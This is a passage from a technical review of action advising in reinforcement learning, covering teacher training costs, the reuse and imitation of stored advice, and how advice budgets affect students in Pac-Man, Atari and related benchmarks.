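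If advice simply gives a student a head start, we can roughly estimate how many students a teacher must advise to make up for its training. A weak student climbs from about 250 points per game to about 2,600, so each game of head start adds about 2,350 points to its total. Over 1,000 games, a student advised by the Q-Teaching teacher that couldn't see the intended action scored about 138,000 points more than with early advising, which needs no training or tuning. That is a head start of about 59 games, so the teacher makes up for its 9,000 training games after about 150 students. For Zimmer's method, the head start is about 100 games, and the teacher makes up for its training after about 5,000 students. With a strong student that doesn't announce its actions, Q-Teaching was only 3 points per game better than early advising, so the teacher would hardly ever make up for its training.

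Q-Teaching's training time looks better when compared with rules that need tuning. Torrey and Taylor's 300,000-game search for a threshold was at least 14 times as long as Q-Teaching's training. A shorter search would probably have found a good threshold too, and the 9,000 games don't include tuning Q-Teaching's own settings, such as its learning rate and exploration schedule. Still, training a teacher doesn't obviously take more games than tuning a threshold.

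The number of games also isn't always the right measure of the resources used in training. Half a million simulated games may take fewer resources than a few hours with a real robot. It could make sense to train the teacher on simulated students and then use it with a real one, provided the learned rule still works with a student it wasn't trained on.

### Moving a learned rule to new students

Fachantidis and colleagues argue that one worst-action teacher could serve very different students, because its reward doesn't depend directly on what the student does. They didn't test this by training a teacher on weak students and then using it with strong ones. The argument is only partly convincing, because the student's behavior still determines which states the teacher sees and how much a suggestion is worth later.

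*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (2020) provides better evidence, though for a different kind of help. Its teacher rescues a simulated lander from danger and returns it to a safe state. The teacher learns which of two kinds of rescue to use as training progresses. Students trained under the learned rule performed about as well as students without a teacher, but had about a thousandth as many failures during training. The same rule gave similar results for students with noisy sensors or a smaller neural network. All of these students had the same task, so the results don't show that a learned rule would work on a different one.

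Some evidence that a teacher can transfer between tasks comes from supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples. The teacher in *Student-Teacher Curriculum Learning via Reinforcement Learning* (2020) learned how to present training data to a program that predicts where in a hospital a patient will be admitted. Without retraining, it then taught a student on a second set of hospital data. That student reached 67% accuracy, compared with 70% for a student whose teacher was trained on that data. The study did not establish why the transfer worked. It is weak evidence about timing advice in a game because patient records, unlike a game, don't change in response to the student's choices.

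### Learning without extra students

Some newer systems adjust the teacher while it helps its one student, so they don't need separate sessions. *When and What to Teach* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) does this with a student that is a small language model carrying out tasks on web pages. When the student fails a task, the system can call a stronger model to demonstrate the whole task, and the student trains on the result. The stronger model often fails too, which wastes the call, so the system records which calls succeeded and skips a call if the stronger model mostly failed on similar tasks. If it has too few similar tasks on record, it makes the call anyway.

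They tested this on a sequence of 125 tasks. The student solved 30 of them without teaching, and the stronger model solved 84. The results depended on how the student trained on the demonstrations. With one method, selective calling reduced the average number of calls from 87 to 70.5, and the student solved 38 tasks instead of 37.5. With the other, calls fell from 76.5 to 55.5, but the student solved 42 tasks instead of 44.5. Selective calling therefore reduced calls by about a quarter with the second method, but it also reduced the student's gain from teaching by about a sixth.

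This rule is easy to learn because it predicts whether the teacher will succeed, which is known as soon as the call ends, rather than how a suggestion will affect the student many episodes later. But it can't identify which demonstrations the student would learn most from.

*Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) uses feedback during the student's training to adjust how often the teacher intervenes. The teacher intervened much less than under an earlier method, and the student eventually outperformed it. This approach needs no separate teaching sessions either, but someone has to choose a reference rate of intervention, so it still requires some of the tuning that a learned rule is meant to avoid.

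A system can also reuse data across budgets. In *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (2025), an agent learns when to request help under a usage limit. The system collects data on the effects of help once, then calculates a rule for any budget within minutes. This works because the agent is no longer learning when it uses the rule. If a student were still learning, this data would soon be out of date.

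A learned rule should also be compared with a simple rule that intervenes equally often. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) tested a trained critic that interrupts a language model when the critic predicts a failure. On one set of questions, the model scored 57% without the critic and 54% with the critic at its best setting. A simple rule that intervened equally often did about as well as the critic, so the learned timing added little. Fachantidis and colleagues made no such comparison in Pac-Man, so it's unclear how much of Q-Teaching's gain comes from choosing the right states.

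### The best player may not be the best teacher

Choosing a better teacher can also get more from a budget, and it can take much less computation than training an advising rule. If several trained agents are available, a few hundred games without any students are enough to see how each one plays. Fachantidis and colleagues found that the agent with the highest average score is not always the best teacher.

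They trained six Pac-Man agents that differed in how they valued later rewards. Five used Q-learning with different discount factors. By a common rule of thumb, an agent with discount factor $\gamma$ looks about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead, which is 10 steps for 0.9 and 1,000 for 0.999. The sixth used R-Learning, which has no discount factor and values an action by how far the rewards that follow exceed the agent's average reward per step.

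Each agent then played 500 games alone. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of an agent's scores divided by their average, so a low value means the agent plays consistently for its level.

| Agent | Average score | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma$ = 0.9 | 3,634 | 1,190 | 0.33 |
| $\gamma$ = 0.05 | 2,754 | 1,133 | 0.41 |
| $\gamma$ = 0.2 | 2,668 | 1,254 | 0.47 |
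| $\gamma$ = 0.999 | 2,608 | 730 | 0.28 |
| $\gamma$ = 0.6 | 2,585 | 1,241 | 0.48 |
| R-Learning | 2,493 | 698 | 0.28 |

(The paper gives 0.44 for the second agent, but its average and standard deviation imply 0.41.)

Each agent then taught students with five different discount factors, giving 1,000 suggestions, one every four steps. The most helpful teachers were the agent with $\gamma$ = 0.999 and the R-Learning agent, which had the lowest average score of all. The R-Learning teacher improved the scores of all five kinds of student. The agent with $\gamma$ = 0.9 scored about 1,000 points more than either of them but helped students less. Matching the discount factors of teacher and student didn't help in general, and a student with $\gamma$ = 0.2 did significantly worse with a teacher that had the same discount factor than with no teacher.

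Fachantidis and colleagues think consistency matters because a student that gets only occasional suggestions needs them to be good whatever it does next. In their experiment, the two most far-sighted teachers helped every kind of student the most, although the researchers had worried that such teachers would mislead short-sighted students. This is possibly because a far-sighted teacher puts a high value on staying alive, and avoiding a ghost is good advice for any student.

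This experiment can't separate consistency from far-sightedness, because the two most consistent agents were also the two that looked furthest ahead. A second experiment used 30 Q-learning teachers with identical settings that differed only in their training experience. Teachers with a lower coefficient of variation tended to have better students, with a rank correlation of −0.3. The correlation between a teacher's average score and its students' scores was equally strong, at 0.3, but narrowly missed statistical significance. So there is little reason to prefer consistency to average score as a criterion, and each accounts for only about 9% of the variation. Consistency is probably most useful for choosing between teachers with similar scores.

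Fachantidis and colleagues suggest R-Learning teachers for students whose discount factor is unknown, such as people. But they tested only student programs that followed every suggestion, and a person might not make a suggested move if its purpose isn't obvious.

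## Can one suggestion be used more than once?

In most of the methods described so far, the student follows a suggestion once and keeps no record of it. If the same situation comes up again, the student has to ask again or rely on its own estimates. It could instead store the advice and repeat it, or train a separate network to imitate the teacher. In one Atari game, a student used at most 25,000 suggestions to choose about 758,000 actions this way. Reuse usually speeds up learning, but it also repeats mistakes, and it can hold back a student that has become better than its teacher.

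### Why following advice once may teach little

*Learning by Reusing Previous Advice in Teacher-Student Paradigm* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a coach who tells a soccer beginner how to shoot from a certain position. The beginner may follow good advice and still miss, because the outcome is partly random. A learner that then forgets the advice will probably try something else next time.

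Following good advice once may hardly change a Q-value. In one experiment, the learning rate is 0.001. Suppose the advised action is worth 100 points, but the student estimates it at 0 and a worse action at 10. Following the advice once raises the first estimate to 0.1. The student would have to take the advised action 106 times in total before it looked better than the other one.

A student with a deep Q-network learns more from each attempt because it stores the outcome and trains on it repeatedly. With the settings in *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the student trains on each stored step about eight times on average. But it sees the same outcome every time, so it doesn't learn how the action would turn out on another occasion or in a slightly different state. A student with no record of past advice may also waste the teacher's budget by asking again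 in nearly identical states.

### Repeating stored advice

Zhu and colleagues studied students that can recognise a state they have visited before, so the advice can go in a table. They tested three rules for repeating it:

- Q-change: repeat the advice as long as its latest use raised the action's Q-value by more than a threshold $\eta$.
- Reuse budget: repeat the advice up to $L$ times in that state.
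- Decaying reuse: repeat the advice with probability $\rho^m$, where $m$ is the number of times the student has already repeated it. With $\rho$ = 0.9, the probability is about 35% after ten repeats.

When the student doesn't reuse old advice, it may ask for new advice, but it becomes less likely to ask the more often it has visited the state. If it doesn't ask, it acts and explores as usual. All reuse stops once the student has spent its budget for asking, so these rules make the budget last longer but don't replace the teacher afterwards.

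The main single-student test used a version of *Super Mario* with randomly generated levels. A trained teacher could give up to 50,000 suggestions over 50,000 episodes. The table shows average rewards over 30 runs.

| Rule | First episode | Whole of training | Last 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | −413 | 1,286 | 1,516 |
| Advice without reuse | −12 | 1,239 | 1,388 |
| Q-change, $\eta$ = 0 | 50 | 1,362 | 1,519 |
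| Reuse budget, $L$ = 5 | 722 | 1,538 | 1,662 |
| Reuse budget, $L$ = 100 | 1,337 | 1,426 | 1,584 |
| Decaying reuse, $\rho$ = 0.9 | 1,083 | 1,520 | 1,644 |
| Decaying reuse, $\rho$ = 0.99 | 1,722 | 1,418 | 1,540 |

Students that used each piece of advice only once did better at first but ended up worse than students with no advice. Zhu and colleagues think the student probably never mastered the advised actions because the game is so random. Repeating advice a few times worked best. Students that repeated it many times started far better but improved less, since they had fewer chances to explore.

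These rewards come from training episodes, so they partly reflect the teacher's skill. The 1,722 points in the first episode are an obvious example, because the student had learned almost nothing by then.

A simulated soccer task gives a fairer comparison, because its test episodes allowed neither advice nor reuse. Three attackers learned from scratch and advised one another, each with a budget of 600 suggestions. At the end of training they scored in 79.1% of test episodes with decaying reuse ($\rho$ = 0.8), 75.3% with advice but no reuse, and 74.1% without advice. With $\rho$ = 0.99, which repeats advice for longer, they scored in only 71.5%, which was worse than without advice.

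Q-change was the least reliable rule. In a third task, four predators had to surround their prey. They took about 450 steps on average with Q-change, 388 without advice, and 313 with the best version of decaying reuse. Q-change depends on the latest result of following the advice, so one lucky or unlucky outcome can make the advice look better or worse than it is.

### Imitating the teacher

A table of past advice, like visit counts, is of little use when the state is an image of the screen. In the 2021 paper on advice imitation, a separate neural network therefore learns to predict the teacher's action from the stored pairs of states and advice. The network uses dropout to estimate its uncertainty, which is lower for states like those it has trained on.

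In this first version, the student took advice in its first 10,000 steps and then trained the network once. After that, in about half of all episodes, the student replaced its random exploratory actions with the network's predictions wherever the network's uncertainty was below 0.01. In 3 million steps, the student reused advice between 67,000 and 105,000 times, depending on the game.

The predictions matched what the teacher would have done 85% of the time in the road-crossing game Freeway, 68% in Pong and only 54% in the racing game Enduro. Even so, the area under the learning curve in Enduro was 27% larger than with early advising alone. Wrong predictions probably did little harm because the student would otherwise have acted at random.

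İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2021), in *Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation*, extended the method so that the network's uncertainty also determines when the student asks. At each step:

1. If the uncertainty is above a threshold and some budget remains, the student asks for advice, follows it and stores it.
2. If the uncertainty is below the threshold and reuse is switched on for this episode, the student takes the action that the network predicts.
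3. Otherwise, the student follows its own policy.

The network usually retrains after every 2,500 new suggestions, and the student then resets the threshold. It takes all the stored states for which the network now predicts the right action and sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of their uncertainty. If the network gets 2,000 states right, about 1,800 of them count as familiar. This avoids trial runs to find a threshold for each game. But the threshold is based on states the network has trained on, so it doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy in new ones.

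The student also no longer limits reuse to exploratory steps. For the first 500,000 steps, it switches reuse on at the start of each episode with a probability of 50%. The probability then falls steadily to 10% by step 2 million and stays there. Over a run of 5 million steps, this allows reuse in about 20% of steps if all episodes are equally long.

### Results in five Atari games

İlhan and colleagues tested the method with a budget of 25,000 suggestions, or 0.5% of the 5 million training steps. They switched off advice and reuse during evaluation. The table shows final scores averaged over three runs. "Accuracy" is the share of reused actions that matched the teacher's choice.

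| Game | No advice | Early advising | Random timing | Full method | Teacher | Steps with reused advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 1,066 | 1,131 | 1,171 | 1,184 | 1,556 | 4.8% | 74% |
| Freeway | 32.0 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 | 28.8 | 17.9% | 95% |
| Pong | 1.0 | 3.7 | 11.5 | 11.8 | 12 | 10.0% | 80% |
| Q*bert | 3,155 | 2,278 | 2,529 | 3,814 | 3,705 | 15.2% | 93% |
| Seaquest | 4,496 | 6,538 | 5,033 | 8,614 | 8,178 | 4.8% | 75% |

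In the game Q*bert, the student reused advice in 15.16% of 5 million steps, or about 758,000 times. That is about 30 reused actions for every suggestion the teacher's budget allowed. In the game Seaquest, the ratio was about ten to one.

The benefit varied just as much. The full method had or tied for the best final score in every game except Freeway, where all the students finished within 0.3 points of one another. In Pong, it was barely better than asking at random times. In Q*bert, ordinary advice lowered the final score, but advice with reuse raised it.

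İlhan and colleagues added their changes one at a time to find out which mattered. In Q*bert, nearly all the improvement came from reusing advice more often. With the automatic threshold but reuse still limited to exploratory steps, the student reused advice in 0.9% of steps and scored 2,359. The longer reuse schedule raised these figures to 14.6% and 3,764. Using the network's uncertainty to decide when to ask added another 50 points, far less than the variation between runs.

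In Seaquest, the older method already reached 8,054 points while reusing advice in just 0.6% of steps. So no single amount of reuse is best, and İlhan and colleagues leave open how to choose the schedule.

### What wrong reuse can cost

An accuracy of 93% still means about 54,000 wrong actions in Q*bert, more than twice the number of suggestions in the budget. It is unclear how much harm they did, because all mismatches count equally toward the accuracy figure. Choosing a different but equally good action does no harm, while one wrong move next to an enemy can end the game.

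Errors matter more when the student has to get several actions right in a row. If each prediction is independently right 95% of the time, the chance of 20 correct predictions in a row is about 36%. At 75%, it is about 0.3%. Real errors probably cluster in certain states, so these figures are rough, but a network with the accuracy seen on Seaquest probably can't reproduce a long manoeuvre reliably.

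Reuse can also slow learning when it replaces the action the student rates highest. The student then may not discover when its estimate for that action is too high, and its stored experience becomes less varied. For this reason, the first imitation method limited reuse to exploratory steps. The results in Q*bert suggest that this limit was too strict, at least with a competent teacher and accurate imitation.

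### Separate uncertainty for asking and for reusing

The imitation network's uncertainty indicates whether the student has received advice in similar states, but not whether it needs any. Sahir's (2022) University of Alberta master's thesis, *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, uses two separate estimates. The student asks for advice when it is uncertain about its own Q-values, and reuses earlier advice when the imitation network is confident.

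Sahir estimates the student's uncertainty with a second network, which uses dropout and is trained on the same data as the student's Q-network. The networks are separate because adding dropout to the Q-network could slow learning. The student asks for advice when its uncertainty is above the 70th percentile of recent values.

Sahir repeated the Atari test with the same budget and teachers of the same strength, but used ten runs per game and a shorter exploration phase. The table shows average evaluation scores over all of training.

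| Game | No advice | Early advising | Student's uncertainty, no reuse | İlhan and colleagues' method | Two uncertainties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 770 | 819 | 820 | 832 | 822 |
| Freeway | 20.4 | 21.9 | 21.4 | 23.4 | 23.5 |
| Pong | −7.1 | −3.6 | −4.1 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Q*bert | 1,463 | 780 | 874 | 1,163 | 1,200 |
| Seaquest | 2,382 | 3,740 | 3,739 | 4,006 | 4,047 |

Using two uncertainties was not significantly better than İlhan and colleagues' method. Sahir, Das and colleagues (2022) call this a surprise in a workshop paper with the same title. In Pong, the two imitation networks were about equally accurate, so changing when the student asked for advice apparently didn't produce a better copy of the teacher. In these games, reusing advice at all seems to matter more than the exact rule for collecting it.

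The thesis also reports different results in two of the games. In Seaquest, early advising reached a final score of 8,132 and İlhan and colleagues' method reached 8,569, a difference well within the margin of error. The gap of about 2,000 points in the original test may therefore be due in large part to its having only three runs, although the different settings could also have contributed.

In Q*bert, reusing advice gave a better final policy but a lower average score over training. The student without advice averaged 1,709 points in the second third of training, compared with 610 for İlhan and colleagues' method. By the end, the student that reused advice was ahead by 3,508 to 2,679. Sahir doesn't establish why, but a student that mostly sees the teacher's good play may not learn to recover from its own early mistakes until it has practised more on its own.

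### Reusing advice across similar states

Broad-persistent advising also applies stored advice to states the student hasn't seen before. In *A Broad-persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning in Robotic Environments*, Nguyen, Cruz and Dazeley (2021) sort states into clusters and store one action per cluster. On exploratory steps without new advice, the student repeats the cluster's stored action with a probability that starts at 80% and falls by 5% per step.

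The reuse experiments had students balance a pole on a cart, with a simulated adviser that gave advice in about 47% of steps and was right 95% of the time. Students that reused advice mastered the task about 100 episodes sooner than those that didn't, averaged over five runs. When the adviser was right only 47% of the time, no better than guessing between the task's two actions, both kinds of student did worse than students learning alone.

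A standard method for choosing the number of clusters gave only three for the pole task and four for a robot that learned from images, so very different situations shared the same stored action.

*Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (Liang and Cruz, 2026) replaces the clusters with a neural network encoder. The encoder converts the 16 most recent states into a list of numbers, which the student compares with the lists stored alongside earlier advice. The student takes the five closest matches above a similarity threshold. If their suggestions agree well enough, it follows the majority when actions are discrete, or the average when they are continuous.

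The table shows how often students reused advice in four simulated tasks. LSTM and Mamba are two types of encoder. In the last task, the four-legged robot can't observe its own forward or sideways speed.

| Method | Pole, discrete actions | Pole, continuous actions | Four-legged robot | Robot with hidden speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Clusters | 6,032 | 5,892 | 141,952 | 73,990 |
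| LSTM encoder | 28,025 | 16,553 | 119,721 | 63,288 |
| Mamba encoder | 27,737 | 17,813 | 127,132 | 99,505 |

Exact matching almost never worked, which confirms that a table of states isn't enough in continuous tasks. The encoder improved early learning in all four tasks, over nine runs per method. In the four-legged robot task, it did so even though students reused advice less often than they did with clusters, which suggests that its matches were better.

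However, the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the encoder first trains on data from the teacher's own play. Its students therefore benefit from far more of the teacher's knowledge than the advice alone provides, which Liang and Cruz acknowledge may explain part of the gain. The adviser also had no fixed budget and gave advice in half of all steps throughout training, so the study shows less about how to reuse advice when it is scarce.

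The method also remained sensitive to bad advice when the adviser's accuracy fell from 100% to 90%. Better matching can find the relevant stored suggestion, but it doesn't check whether that suggestion was correct.

### When stored advice goes out of date

Good advice can become bad as the student improves. In the continuous version of the pole task, Liang and Cruz found that the encoder helped early on but could lower rewards later. With the four-legged robot, a looser similarity threshold sped up early learning, but the student then kept using unsuitable advice and never settled on a good policy.

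İlhan and colleagues' schedule reduces this risk but doesn't depend on how well the student is doing. In Freeway, students ended up scoring about 32 points, compared with the teacher's 28.8, yet they still switched reuse on in a tenth of episodes until the end of training. Reuse was off during evaluation, so the evaluation scores don't show any resulting loss. A real robot that kept practising this way would sometimes follow a policy worse than its own. Sahir suggests letting the probability of reuse fall to zero.

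Another option is to stop guiding the student once it has nearly caught up with the teacher. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *RetireOPD*, tried this with language models that learn to carry out household tasks in a text-based simulation. The teacher is a model of the same size that has learned to use written tips the student never sees. The student learns both from ordinary rewards and by being trained to match the teacher on every word or part of a word. This guidance is much denser than action advice, and it has no budget.

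The student stops using the teacher when the gap between their predictions no longer shrinks and the student's success rate reaches 90% of the teacher's. With a model of 3 billion parameters, this happened after 60 training steps, and the student eventually succeeded in 93.8% of tasks, compared with 82.8% when it used the teacher throughout and 75.0% when it trained without one. The teacher succeeded in 79.7%.

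Dropping the teacher at some point seems to matter more than the exact timing. Variants that dropped it at various points between steps 50 and 100 still had success rates between 89.0% and 91.4%, with no clear advantage for stopping earlier or later.

A student that reuses action advice usually doesn't know its teacher's success rate, so it can't apply the same rule directly. It could compare its own scores in episodes with and without reuse, and stop when reuse no longer helps. İlhan and colleagues' method would make this easy because it already switches reuse on or off for whole episodes, but they didn't test this comparison.

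## How much more does a student learn from a larger budget?

Advice can greatly speed up learning, but the gain per suggestion falls as the budget grows, and too much advice can slow a student down. Under the standard conditions for convergence, no finite budget changes a student's final performance. Deep networks often end at different levels because their training doesn't meet those conditions. Few studies vary the budget while keeping everything else fixed. In the clearest one, five times as much advice slowed learning in most cases.

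### Why finite advice leaves the final level unchanged

Zhan and Taylor (2015), in *Online Transfer Learning in Reinforcement Learning Domains*, proved that Q-learning and Sarsa still converge when a teacher gives a finite number of suggestions. For Q-learning with a table, the student must try every action in every state infinitely often, and its learning rates must satisfy

$$\sum_t \alpha_t = \infty \qquad\qquad \sum_t \alpha_t^2 < \infty$$

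The left-hand condition keeps the rates large enough to correct any initial error. The right-hand condition makes them shrink fast enough for random noise to average out. Rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy both. The Q-values then converge to those of the best possible policy, whatever their starting values.

Advice doesn't prevent the student from converging. A teacher with 1,000 suggestions gives the last one at some finite step, and from then on the student is an ordinary learner with unusual starting values. It therefore ends up with the same Q-values as a student that never had a teacher, even if the advice was bad. Zhan and Taylor add that even an unlimited budget wouldn't prevent convergence, as long as the student keeps trying every action in every state. Convergence therefore depends more on the student's exploration than on the size of the budget.

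Sarsa's Q-values depend on the actions the student takes, so a Sarsa student must also explore less and less over time, without ever stopping. The proofs extend to students that learn weights for features, but under stricter conditions. For Sarsa, a small change in the weights must change the student's behavior only slightly. The usual rule of taking the highest-valued action 95% of the time doesn't satisfy this, because a tiny change in the weights can alter which action has the highest value. The features also limit how accurate the final estimates can be.

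*Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* relies on this result when it compares a student's choices with the policy the student will eventually reach rather than with the teacher's policy.

### What 1,000 suggestions were worth in a simple task

Zhan and Taylor tested their result on a chain of 50 states. The student starts at one end, moves left or right, and loses a point per step until it reaches the other end. It acts at random on 10% of steps. Each teacher could give up to 1,000 suggestions over 300 episodes, and the figures are averages over 300 runs.

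| Teacher | Total reward | Steps saved per suggestion | Reward in the last episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal (always right) | −29,007 | 13.3 | −54.0 |
| Random | −41,671 | 0.7 | −54.6 |
| None | −42,355 | – | −54.1 |
| Harmful (always left) | −43,965 | −1.6 | −54.3 |

The final rewards are almost identical and close to the best possible. The shortest route takes 49 steps. A student that has learned this route but acts at random in a tenth of its steps moves left about once every 20 steps, so it advances 0.9 states per step on average and needs about 54 steps.

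A harmful suggestion delayed a student by only about 1.6 steps. The bad move takes one step and undoing it usually takes another, so the harmful teacher slowed the students but did little lasting damage to what they learned. Harmful advice would do more damage in a task where one wrong move ends the episode.

The 13 steps saved by each good suggestion partly reflect the teacher's skill rather than what the student learned, because the total reward includes the training episodes. If the teacher used its budget at the start, it guided the student through the whole chain about 20 times, while a beginner without advice was still moving back and forth.

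These figures also put a limit on what a larger budget could achieve. Advising at every step of 300 episodes, each 49 steps long, would take 14,700 suggestions and save about 27,700 steps compared with no advice. The first 1,000 suggestions already saved 13,300 steps, so the other 13,700 could save at most 14,300 more, or about one step each. Returns must eventually diminish in any task that the student would eventually master alone, because advice can't save more than the total reward the student would otherwise lose while learning.

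### Good and bad advice in Pac-Man

Zhan and Taylor also gave 1,000 suggestions to Sarsa students in Pac-Man, with 30 students per teacher. One teacher corrected the student's mistakes, one suggested random moves, and one suggested the worst move whenever the student was about to make a mistake. Compared with no advice, the first teacher raised the total reward by 7.5%, the second lowered it by 1.5%, and the third lowered it by 3.2%.

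Bad advice did relatively more harm here than in the chain. The loss from the worst advice was 43% of the gain from good advice, compared with 12% in the chain. A teacher that replaced good moves would probably do more harm still, because this one only replaced moves that were already mistakes.

After 1,000 episodes, students with the correcting teacher scored 3,747, those with the worst advice 3,775, and those with no advice 3,767. Students with the random teacher scored 3,650, 117 points below those with no advice. That gap is about three standard errors, given the spread Zhan and Taylor report, so it probably isn't chance. But it's odd that students with the worst advice showed no such gap. The random teacher's students may have needed more time.

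Neither experiment strictly meets the conditions of the theorems, so the results illustrate the theory but can't confirm it. Both use fixed learning rates (0.9 in the chain and 0.001 in Pac-Man), and the squares of a fixed rate add up to infinity. The Pac-Man students also never reduce their exploration.

### When training ends before the theorem applies

The theorem gives no estimate of how long convergence takes. Suppose a student gets a reward only after 20 particular moves in a row, with four actions to choose from each time. Acting at random, it succeeds about once in a trillion attempts. It will eventually learn the task without advice, but too slowly to be practical.

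The proofs that advised and unadvised students eventually perform equally well cover only students that use tables or weighted features, not deep neural networks. In *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, students trained for 3 million steps, and some received 10,000 suggestions at the start. The advised students finished at 6.7 points in Pong, compared with −2.8 for students without advice, and at 30.4 in Freeway, compared with 26.9. These are averages over only three runs, but the gap in Pong is still large.

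Part of such a gap may close with more training. When İlhan and colleagues later trained students for 5 million steps with 25,000 suggestions, early advising beat no advice by less than 3 points in Pong and 0.1 in Freeway. Students without advice seem to have been catching up, although the two studies also differ in other ways, including the budget. In Q*bert, early advising ended below no advice.

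Shihab and colleagues also tested whether the advantage fades, using a language model as the adviser in their grid world. After 60 episodes, their student was ahead of one that never asked for advice by 0.029. In a separate run of 500 episodes, the advantage at the end was 0.016, with a margin of error of 0.022. They interpret this as an early advantage that fades. They may be right, but the margin of error is wide enough that the advantage could also have stayed at 0.029.

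Zhan and Taylor also offer a more practical definition, under which a student has converged once each update changes its Q-values by less than some small amount. They conclude that finite advice can't improve such a student's final performance. That conclusion seems too strong to me as a general claim, because a student stuck with a bad policy can also have Q-values that barely change.

 The Pac-Man students that had practised without power pellets were in roughly that position, and advice got them out of it.

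### Five times the budget

Most studies of action advising use a single budget for each task, so they don't show how much more a student would learn from a larger one. Zhu and colleagues used one budget for each of their three tasks, and *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* leaves other budgets to future work. Comparing results across papers doesn't show the effect of budget either, because the tasks, students and lengths of training all differ.

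*Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* is an exception. It tested budgets of 50,000 and 250,000 suggestions in the five MinAtar games, or 3.3% and 16.7% of the 1.5 million training steps. The table shows the area under the learning curve in thousands.

| Game | No advice | Early advising, 50,000 | Early advising, 250,000 | Advice novelty, 50,000 | Advice novelty, 250,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
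| Asterix | 11.0 | 24.2 | 18.5 | 24.4 | 18.7 |
| Breakout | 44.5 | 52.5 | 51.0 | 97.1 | 87.7 |
| Freeway | 5.2 | 9.2 | 6.6 | 9.0 | 7.6 |
| Seaquest | 4.3 | 24.8 | 18.0 | 33.0 | 30.5 |
| Space Invaders | 125.1 | 148.6 | 124.1 | 148.4 | 123.2 |

With both rules, the larger budget gave a smaller area in every game. In Space Invaders, it eliminated the entire benefit of advice. On average, the extra 200,000 suggestions did more harm than good, at least by this measure.

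Suppose a student with early advising learned nothing from the extra 200,000 suggestions, and its learning curve simply started 200,000 steps later. With one evaluation every 1,000 steps, its total score across evaluations would fall by 200 times its final score. In Asterix, where the final score was about 23.7, that would be a loss of about 4,700 points, compared with an actual loss of 5,750. The loss was also a little larger than a pure delay would cause in Freeway and Seaquest, and a little smaller in Space Invaders. Breakout was apparently the only game in which students learned much from the extra advice.

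The study's explanation is that students who keep following the teacher don't collect enough experience of their own choices. This fits the results in *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where students reused advice only in place of random exploration and showed no sign of harm.

Final scores changed less than the areas did. With early advising, the scores fell from 23.7 to 22.2 in Asterix and from 9.2 to 7.5 in Freeway, stayed about the same in Seaquest and Space Invaders, and rose from 59.8 to 67.2 in Breakout. Too much advice mostly delayed learning, roughly as one would expect from Zhan and Taylor's theory.

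Testing two budgets isn't enough to find the best one, which could be anywhere below 250,000. The comparison also slightly favors the smaller budget, because the study tuned its thresholds for that budget.

### The best rule depends on the budget

Random timing held up much better under the larger budget. In Breakout, its area rose from 83.8 to 96.0, and in Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders it fell by only 6% to 9%. A student that asks at random in half of all steps still chooses its own actions in the other half.

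This changed the ranking of the rules. The table shows the average difference in area from early advising with the same budget.

| Rule | 50,000 suggestions | 250,000 suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Advice novelty | +23.3% | +31.4% |
| State novelty | +22.5% | +26.5% |
| Uncertainty | +17.0% | +40.1% |
| Random timing | +13.9% | +37.0% |

Early advising got worse, so the higher percentages on the right don't mean that the rules improved. But random timing rose from last place to second. Advice novelty ranked first by final score with both budgets.

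The study's grid world is a more extreme example, with budgets of 5% and 50% of the 100,000 training steps. Early advising collapsed with the larger budget. Random timing, which had been useless with the smaller budget, did better than no advice with the larger one, though still not well. A rule that works best at one budget may therefore be a poor choice at another, and a comparison at a single budget can't show this.

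Shihab and colleagues found something similar with their language-model advisers. On the task of walking to an object, 139 questions helped about as much as 75. Asking at every step, about 3,400 times, cut the average return from 0.093 to 0.056. The rule for asking differed between these cases, and the adviser was often wrong, so the drop reflects bad advice as well as too much of it. On their second task, no number of questions helped. They also chose one fixed budget using four tasks and applied it to a fifth, where it did slightly worse on average than that task's own best budget.

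### Is there a minimum useful budget?

In some tasks a very small budget probably achieves nothing. In the task above, where a reward requires 20 correct moves in a row, a teacher with 20 suggestions can lead the student to the reward once. A teacher with 10 leaves the student halfway, with about a one-in-a-million chance of guessing the remaining moves.

The minimum also depends on how the teacher spreads its advice. If it advises on a random half of the steps and the student guesses on the rest, each move has a 62.5% chance of being right, and the student gets all 20 right about once in 12,000 attempts. A budget of 5,000 would last only about 500 attempts, so the student would most likely never see the reward. If the teacher instead advised on every step from the start, it could lead the student to the reward 250 times with the same budget.

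Real tasks are usually more forgiving, since a student can often recover from a wrong move. Still, this is a plausible reason why 5,000 suggestions at random times were useless in the grid world while early advice worked. It also suggests that returns don't diminish from the first suggestion. In tasks with rare rewards, they may be close to zero up to some budget, rise steeply, and then level off or fall. No study cited here tests enough budgets to check this.

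### Why students leave advice unused

Many rules stop asking before the budget runs out, as RCMP did in the grid world. In the rule that Zhu and colleagues build on, the probability of asking falls with the number of earlier visits $n$ to the state:

$$P_{\text{ask}} = (1 + v)^{-\sqrt{n}}$$

With $v = 2$, their setting for *Super Mario*, the student's probability of asking about a state is one in three after one visit, one in nine after four and one in 27 after nine. Even with unlimited visits, it would ask fewer than three questions per state on average. The number of states the student visits therefore limits its questions, whatever the budget.

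Students that reused advice asked even less, because they could repeat stored answers instead. In *Super Mario*, students using the two best reuse rules spent far less of the budget than the student without reuse, and earned more reward. İlhan and colleagues' student asked least in Freeway, probably because it crosses the same small area repeatedly and soon has advice for most of what it sees.

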